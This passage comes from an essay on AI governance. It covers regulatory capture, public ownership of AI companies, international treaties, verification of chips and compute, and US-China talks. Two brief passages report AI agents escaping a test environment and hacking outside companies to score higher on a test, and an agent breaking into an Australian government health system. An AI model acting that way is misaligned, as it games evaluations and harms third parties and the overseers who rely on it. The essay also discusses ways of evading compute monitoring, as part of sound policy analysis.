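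David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Stigler's theory gives the charge some support, because rules can burden small companies more than large ones. If the assessments cost $50 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but 0.1% for one with $50 billion. Officials with the power to block training could also use it mainly against newcomers.

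The waiting period is harder to explain as a favour to the leading companies. If only the company with the strongest model had to wait, its followers would use the time to catch up, and the 90-day wait is about as long as its lead over the best open-weight model. If every American frontier developer had to wait after each large advance, their ranking might stay the same, but foreign companies not covered by the law would gain on them all. Anthropic could still benefit from other parts of the plan.

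Support from rival executives also doesn't show whether a law would protect the leading companies. Companies that sincerely fear a race would want a law that binds everyone, and so would companies that wanted to form a cartel. The law's details are better evidence than the companies' motives. A law is less likely to protect the leaders if its duties grow with a company's size, if the regulator publishes its tests and if a small developer can appeal a refusal cheaply.

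*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026) is an attack from the left on a draft bill that Anthropic supports. The bill would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, the same figures SB 53 uses to define a catastrophic risk. Ackerman reads this as permission for AI to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. But Ackerman is right that whoever sets the threshold decides which dangers the regulator can ignore, and a company should not have the main say in that.

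### Failures that stay out of sight

Incident-reporting laws work only if failures come to light. Niu argues in *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) that a more capable administration can make failures harder for the public to see. The title refers to imperial China, where the emperor made the final decision but ministers often controlled which papers reached him. In a story about the Qin court, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer. Niu thinks AI could play a milder version of the chancellor's role, because an official who relies on its summaries and drafts sees only what the software has selected.

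Niu tested part of this idea using data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. He or she measured state capacity with a United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1, and checked whether a public database recorded any AI incident in each country each year. A rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident.

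With only 80 observations, the study has little statistical power, and its main result is significant only at the 10% level. The result's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about one. A second test was significant at the 5% level but used only 48 observations from six countries. Where the database recorded incidents, the index had no clear relation to their number.

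Even a precise result could mean either that capable governments prevent failures or that they handle complaints so smoothly that journalists never hear about them. Niu accepts that the data can't distinguish these explanations, and offers cases where serious harm stayed hidden. Australia, for example, scored very well on digital government while its automated Robodebt scheme was wrongly demanding money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. This went on for years before a royal commission exposed what had happened.

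The study is therefore weak evidence that capable states hide AI failures, but a good reason not to treat a short list of incidents as proof of safety. Niu recommends that AI systems used in important decisions record the evidence they left out as well as the evidence they used. An AI regulator could do the same for its own decisions, particularly if it starts using companies' own models to read their safety reports.

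### Public ownership

A government that owned the AI companies would not have to regulate them from outside. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large ones. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Altman had floated a smaller version, in which each leading AI company would give American sovereign funds 5% of its shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Trump has also spoken of giving the public a stake.

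Ackerman wants to fully nationalise AI companies without paying their owners. He considers AI a weapon of mass destruction, and thinks a few executives should not control a technology that some of their own researchers believe could kill everyone. He hopes to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct some industrial production. His plan would face serious legal obstacles. Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running steel mills he had seized. The Constitution also requires fair compensation when the government takes private property.

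In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes full or partial government ownership of AI companies. Like Hayek, he sees markets as a way of discovering which ideas work. Government ownership would require officials to decide which firms and technical approaches to support, and he expects them to choose badly and discourage competition. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His argument is more convincing for products, where customers can tell what works, than for catastrophic risks, where learning by trial and error which models are too dangerous could itself cause a catastrophe.

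A regulator that is also a shareholder has a conflict of interest. Suppose it delays an unsafe model, and the company's value falls by 2%, from $1 trillion to $980 billion. A government with a 5% stake loses $1 billion, and one with a 50% stake loses $10 billion. Governments already have a financial interest in company profits, since the United States takes 21% of them in tax. But tax revenue comes from every industry, while the value of a government's shares depends on particular companies. If the government owned 5% of each leading AI company, as Altman reportedly suggested, it would have no reason to prefer one of them to another, but it would lose money whenever a newcomer or a free open-weight model took their customers.

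The US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both developing nuclear power and keeping it safe, and critics accused it of neglecting safety. Congress split it up in 1974 and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Norway avoided this problem by creating a state oil company and a separate petroleum regulator in 1972. A public stake in AI companies would be less risky if an independent fund held the shares and had no influence over the regulator.

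Government ownership would give officials more control over AI companies and more information about what happens inside them, but it would do much less to prevent misuse. Ackerman wants to take AI away from executives he distrusts, yet that would hand it to the same government that demanded Claude without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic could refuse and sue because it was a separate company, whereas a state-owned developer would probably have had to comply.

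## Can rival states govern a technology together?

Even a government that owned every AI company on its territory could not give orders to AI companies in another country. Nobody holds a monopoly of force over states, so they face one another much as people do where there is no state. Political scientists call this anarchy, meaning the absence of a ruler, not chaos.

### The longest-lasting anarchy

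Relations between states are the best counterexample to the premise that someone always acquires a monopoly of force. States have had no common ruler for some five thousand years, far longer than the three centuries or more that medieval Iceland went without one. Leeson and Stringham used this example against Holcombe. They argued that even a small country can inflict heavy losses on a stronger one that defeats it, through guerrilla fighting or terrorism, so unequal power need not produce a world government. They also suggested that violence between states is rarer than violence between people in New York's Central Park. But they were comparing the number of fights rather than the number of deaths, and the Second World War alone killed at least 60 million people.

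The example is also weaker evidence about individuals than about states. Thomas Hobbes, who thought life without a state would be miserable, noticed in 1651 that kings had no state above them but avoided that misery, because each still protected the work of his own subjects. A country is also less vulnerable than a person, who has to sleep and can die from a single blow, because it can keep guards awake all night and survive losing a battle.

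States have formed something like Cowen's network of protection agencies. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can authorise force against other countries and veto any measure against themselves. But they can't tax or disarm one another, so their network is far from being a world state.

This anarchy is also the hardest problem for AI governance. A country that slows its AI companies bears all the disadvantages of doing so, while every country shares the added safety. A legislature can solve such a free-rider problem within a country by binding everyone, but no legislature can bind both the United States and China.

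### Wendt's world state

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that this anarchy will end, probably within 100 to 200 years. He thought two forces were pushing states together. As weapons become more destructive, a state acting alone is less able to protect its people. People and groups also struggle to be recognised as equals, and an international order that denies some of them recognition will keep producing conflict.

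Wendt expected the world to pass through five stages:

1. States recognise no rules and may destroy one another.
2. They accept each other's right to exist, but still fight limited wars.
3. They settle disputes peacefully, but don't defend each other against outsiders.
4. They defend one another against any aggressor, though each can still back out.
5. A common authority can order them to act, and none can lawfully refuse.

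Countries could keep their own armies in the last stage, so Wendt's world state might look more like a binding alliance than an empire.

Vaughn Shannon objected to Wendt's argument in 2005 that leaders who can choose whether to cooperate can also choose to stop. Recent history supports that objection. Many peoples sought recognition by founding their own states, which is largely why the United Nations has nearly four times as many members as it had in 1945. Nuclear weapons can also keep states separate, because nobody can safely conquer a country that has them. The European Union is better evidence for Wendt, since its members obey a common court, but they kept their armies and Britain left in 2020. Wendt describes a possible route to a world state without showing that states must take it. Even if he is right, a world state would probably arrive too late to govern the AI systems companies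 are building now.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom doesn't predict a world government, but argues that people may need something close to one to survive. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom describes four ways this could happen:

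- Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction. For instance, physics might have allowed people to make nuclear bombs from glass, metal and a battery.
- Powerful states can cause mass destruction, and gain by striking first.
- Millions of people each gain by doing a little damage, and the total is ruinous.
- An experiment has a terrible effect that nobody foresaw.

The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless both governments can stop almost any individual from acting and the world can reliably solve its most serious coordination problems.

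Suppose a million people can each build a weapon that would destroy civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them uses it that year is 1 − (0.999999)^1,000,000, or about 63%. If the police stop 99% of attempts, the chance falls to about 1% a year, but that is still about 63% over a century, so policing would have to be nearly perfect. Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with software alerting officers to suspicious behaviour.

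Such a system could itself be a catastrophe, as Bostrom accepted. Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian governments have weakened partly because their people and leaders could see freer and richer countries abroad. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that one would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. That figure is a guess, as is any estimate of how many black balls are in the urn. Defences may also improve along with weapons, as vaccines have against some diseases.

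The hypothesis doesn't show that every dangerous technology requires a world state. If building a technology takes rare materials or enormous factories, governments need to watch only a few sites. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) in reply to people who think a ban on superhuman AI would require a worldwide tyranny. He points out that some people in the 1940s thought controlling nuclear weapons would require one too, but countries slowed the weapons' spread without it.

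### Nuclear weapons: one failure and one partial success

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. On June 14, 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would inspect every country, and no Security Council member could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, which then had about nine bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. A United Nations commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

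The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required much less of the countries that already had the bomb. Five could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any, and in return could get help with civilian nuclear power. Many of these non-nuclear members were also allies of the United States or the Soviet Union, whose protection substituted for having their own bomb. In Cowen's terms, the established agencies had agreed to keep newcomers out.

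To check that states keep their promise not to build nuclear weapons, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. They try to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. The agency has no troops, but it can report a violation to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions if no permanent member vetoes them.

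President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs. But Iraq hid a weapons programme partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited, and the International Atomic Energy Agency gained wider powers only after the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. Some countries also enforced limits on their own, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

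The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both dealt with nuclear technology, so the technology's physical features can't explain why only the treaty took effect. The treaty had a better chance because it let the strongest states keep their weapons.

### Ozone and germs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. Substitutes were affordable, and a country that cheated would expose its own people to more ultraviolet light. Members had to halve their use by the end of the 1990s, and in 1990 they agreed to a complete phase-out. They also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. Every country in the United Nations has joined,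 and production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

Cheating still happened, but it could be detected from air measurements. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising since 2012. A year later, another team traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, had none of these advantages. A small laboratory can grow dangerous germs with the same equipment it uses to make vaccines, and the treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme that employed perhaps 60,000 people at its peak. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. A senior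 scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they would expose trade secrets without catching cheaters.

### How frontier AI compares

| | Few producers | Visible activity | Cheap substitute | Cheater shares the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
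| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Mostly | For allies | Partly |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | For nuclear powers | Partly |
| Limits on frontier AI | For chips | For large data centres | No | Disputed |

Chips are the part of AI best suited to an agreement between rival states. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the great majority of the most advanced chips, and making them requires machines from the Dutch company ASML, so a few governments could track new chips from the factory. But when governments use their control over the supply, they give China a reason to stop relying on foreign chips. Asia Times reported in May 2026 that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Nvidia had delivered none, because Beijing was urging companies to prefer domestic chips.

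China is well behind in computing power. Epoch AI's March 2025 dataset of large AI computing clusters put about 75% of the capacity in the United States and 15% in China, though these shares are rough because the dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI computing. In November 2026, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At that ratio, a training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take the Chinese site about 14 months. That would give inspectors time to notice a forbidden run there, but being behind also makes China less likely to accept limits that would keep it behind, as it did the Soviet Union in 1946.

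The largest data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimated in September that the computers in Colossus 2 could draw 946 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Satellite images can show such a site's cooling equipment and power lines, but not what its chips are calculating.

A trained model is much easier to hide than the data center that produced it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Stealing a model, unlike stealing uranium, creates another copy, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. An agreement that relied on chips could therefore limit the training of new models far better than the use of existing ones.

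Governments also disagree about whether a country that cheated would share the harm. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton arguing that no country wants AI to take over, just as neither side in the Cold War wanted a nuclear war. But a country might hope to use AI for an attack that hurts only its enemies. A Lawfare review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also objects that the prediction that superhuman AI would kill everyone remains unproven.

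### Checking chips and data centres

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one way to check how AI models are trained. Governments would register every advanced chip when it left the factory. Each chip would occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from randomly chosen chips, and the owner would have to hand over training records that explained them. The inspectors would then repeat small parts of the training to see whether the records were true.

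Random checks can detect cheating with few inspections. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss every offender is 0.99^300, or about 5%. But if the 10,000 chips were never registered, inspectors would miss them even if they checked every chip on the register.

Some proposals would also verify chips' locations. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. Smugglers could defeat this by copying the chip's secret key to another device. Owners could also disconnect a chip so that it doesn't reply, though the missing reply would at least give inspectors a reason to visit.

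The more chips a secret site needs, the harder it is to hide. The table assumes that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The training run is 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. The last column uses the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability about every eight months.

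| Chips | Electricity | Time today | Time for the same ability in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 290 days | 13 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days | 1 day |

A site with 10,000 chips would use 14 megawatts, as many ordinary factories do, so it would not stand out from above. Today it would have to stay hidden for most of a year to finish its computation, but after three years of better methods it could finish in two weeks. A limit on computing power therefore gets weaker unless governments keep lowering it, and each reduction brings more ordinary computing under inspection. Stopping the publication of better methods would slow this down, but governments would then have to police research as well as chips.

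Inspection can also expose secrets. Someone who can examine a company's training records might steal its methods, and some data centres are used for military work. Techniques that confirm a claim without revealing anything else would help, but they would have to withstand tampering by a government that owns the chips and can take them apart.

### A ban backed by force

Yudkowsky proposes the strictest limits. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he calls for a worldwide ban on making AI much more capable and for gathering the expensive chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Yudkowsky argues that a national ban would be useless because a superhuman AI built in Iceland could kill people everywhere, and that closing 5% of AI research would only delay the disaster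 slightly.

Yudkowsky admits that the ban would rest on force, but distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid from force that comes without warning. He says that if North Korea built an unmonitored data centre, the United States and China should first use diplomacy and make clear how frightened they were. As a last resort, he thinks they should destroy it with conventional weapons, even though North Korea has nuclear ones. He firmly opposes violence by individuals, which he says would not stop AI and would harm the cause.

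One commenter accepted the case for predictable force but denied that only states could supply it. The commenter argued that Parliament fought Charles I to defend rules the king himself was breaking. This is a fair warning about trusting any government to enforce the ban. But Yudkowsky's scheme needs force that reaches every country, and only the strongest states have that.

The nuclear precedent supports only part of the proposal. It shows that rivals can cooperate to slow the spread of a weapon without a world government. But the nuclear treaty has survived several failures, including North Korea's development of nuclear weapons, whereas by Yudkowsky's reasoning one failure of an AI ban could kill everyone. The ban would have to work much better than the nuclear treaty, even though AI is easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Its supporters would answer that an imperfect ban is better than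 none if the danger is as great as they believe.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states could restrain one another without a treaty. They reasoned that no great power would let a rival gain control of the world through AI. If one came close, others would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and if necessary with missiles, so each country would hesitate to try. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the situation. They also wanted governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

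The plan has the advantage of relying on self-interest rather than trust. But unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, it requires a country to strike first, on disputed evidence about what a data centre might soon produce. The target could copy its model to other sites before the attack. Sabotage may also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, broke about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within months. A short delay might still matter in a close AI race, but a mistaken missile strike could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

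### The letter from AI company employees

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies made a more modest proposal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

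Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories a few days later. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are small, but many of the most senior researchers signed.

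The letter calls for the ability to slow down but does not call for a slowdown, so people who disagree about the danger could sign it. One OpenAI signatory opposes stopping, while another wants the option of an indefinite ban. Soares complained that the letter was too mild and that its talk of security measures made superhuman AI sound like an ordinary problem. Others saw even preparation as a step toward international tyranny. That fear would be stronger if the tools gave one body control over all computing. Tools for counting chips or comparing safety tests are less dangerous, though a government could misuse any system that records who owns powerful computers.

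Dean Ball, who signed for OpenAI, thinks the United States and China could begin without other countries. They would not have to negotiate with nearly 200 governments, and they are home to most of the leading AI companies. They would still need Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation to control the chip supply.

### Does rivalry defeat every limit?

Many opponents of such plans accept that AI is dangerous but think any limit would be self-defeating, because a country that obeyed it would fall behind one that cheated. Their best historical example is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which expanded after President Richard Nixon ended the American one in 1969.

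A simple calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose a secret breakthrough would be worth 100 to a state and getting caught would cost it 50. If d is the chance of getting caught, cheating pays when

100(1 − d) > 50d,

which is true when d is below two-thirds. If the state thinks the breakthrough would be worth 1,000, cheating pays unless the chance of getting caught is above 95%. So the more decisive governments expect AI to be, the better the inspections need to be. This is a serious problem for agreements about superhuman AI, which many people expect to decide who rules the world.

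The calculation changes if the breakthrough is dangerous to the cheater. Suppose it brings a gain of 1,000 half the time and a disaster with a loss of 2,000 the other half. Its expected value is then 500 − 1,000 = −500, and a government that believed this would not want it even if nobody was watching. Evidence about the danger could therefore help sustain an agreement as much as better inspections would. But a government that thinks its own engineers are unusually careful may still take the risk.

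A country can also survive falling behind in one technology. The United States could deter the Soviet Union without germ weapons because it had nuclear ones. A country that kept an AI agreement would be safer if it could defend its networks and resume development quickly. Rivalry is therefore a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one against limits that each side can verify and can abandon if the other cheats.

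### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue* describes the two years after the Geneva meeting as a freeze in direct talks on AI safety. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks in Beijing in May 2026.

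During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. CCTV News, citing CNN, reports that the American military recently prepared to board a merchant ship because an AI-assisted report had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material, but an officer caught the error in time.

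A hotline is useful only if governments have something to report. According to CCTV News, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data system in June 2026. OpenAI noticed in August and told Australia on September 10. If an AI company takes that long to warn an ally of its own government, a hotline between presidents will not speed up the warning much. Laws that require companies to report incidents quickly would help more.

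Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but neither side can easily check whether the other is complying. An officer who approves every target in two seconds is still involved in the decision, and satellite images can't show whether he read the report before approving.

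Before the meeting, Bessent said that the governments also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new limits because he wanted to keep the American lead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American restrictions on chips as a test of the truce.

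Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that agreements between leaders tend to produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on both sides can test models, define thresholds and act on the results. None of the commitments announced by late November limits a particular chip, data centre or model.

The US and Chinese governments may find it easiest to agree to keep dangerous models away from others. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Bessent's hope, after the May summit, for a protocol to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such a protocol would let the strongest states keep what they have. But terrorists can download open-weight models, and the best ones come from Chinese companies. Beijing would have to restrain some of its most successful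 developers, and it would probably want better access to American chips in return.
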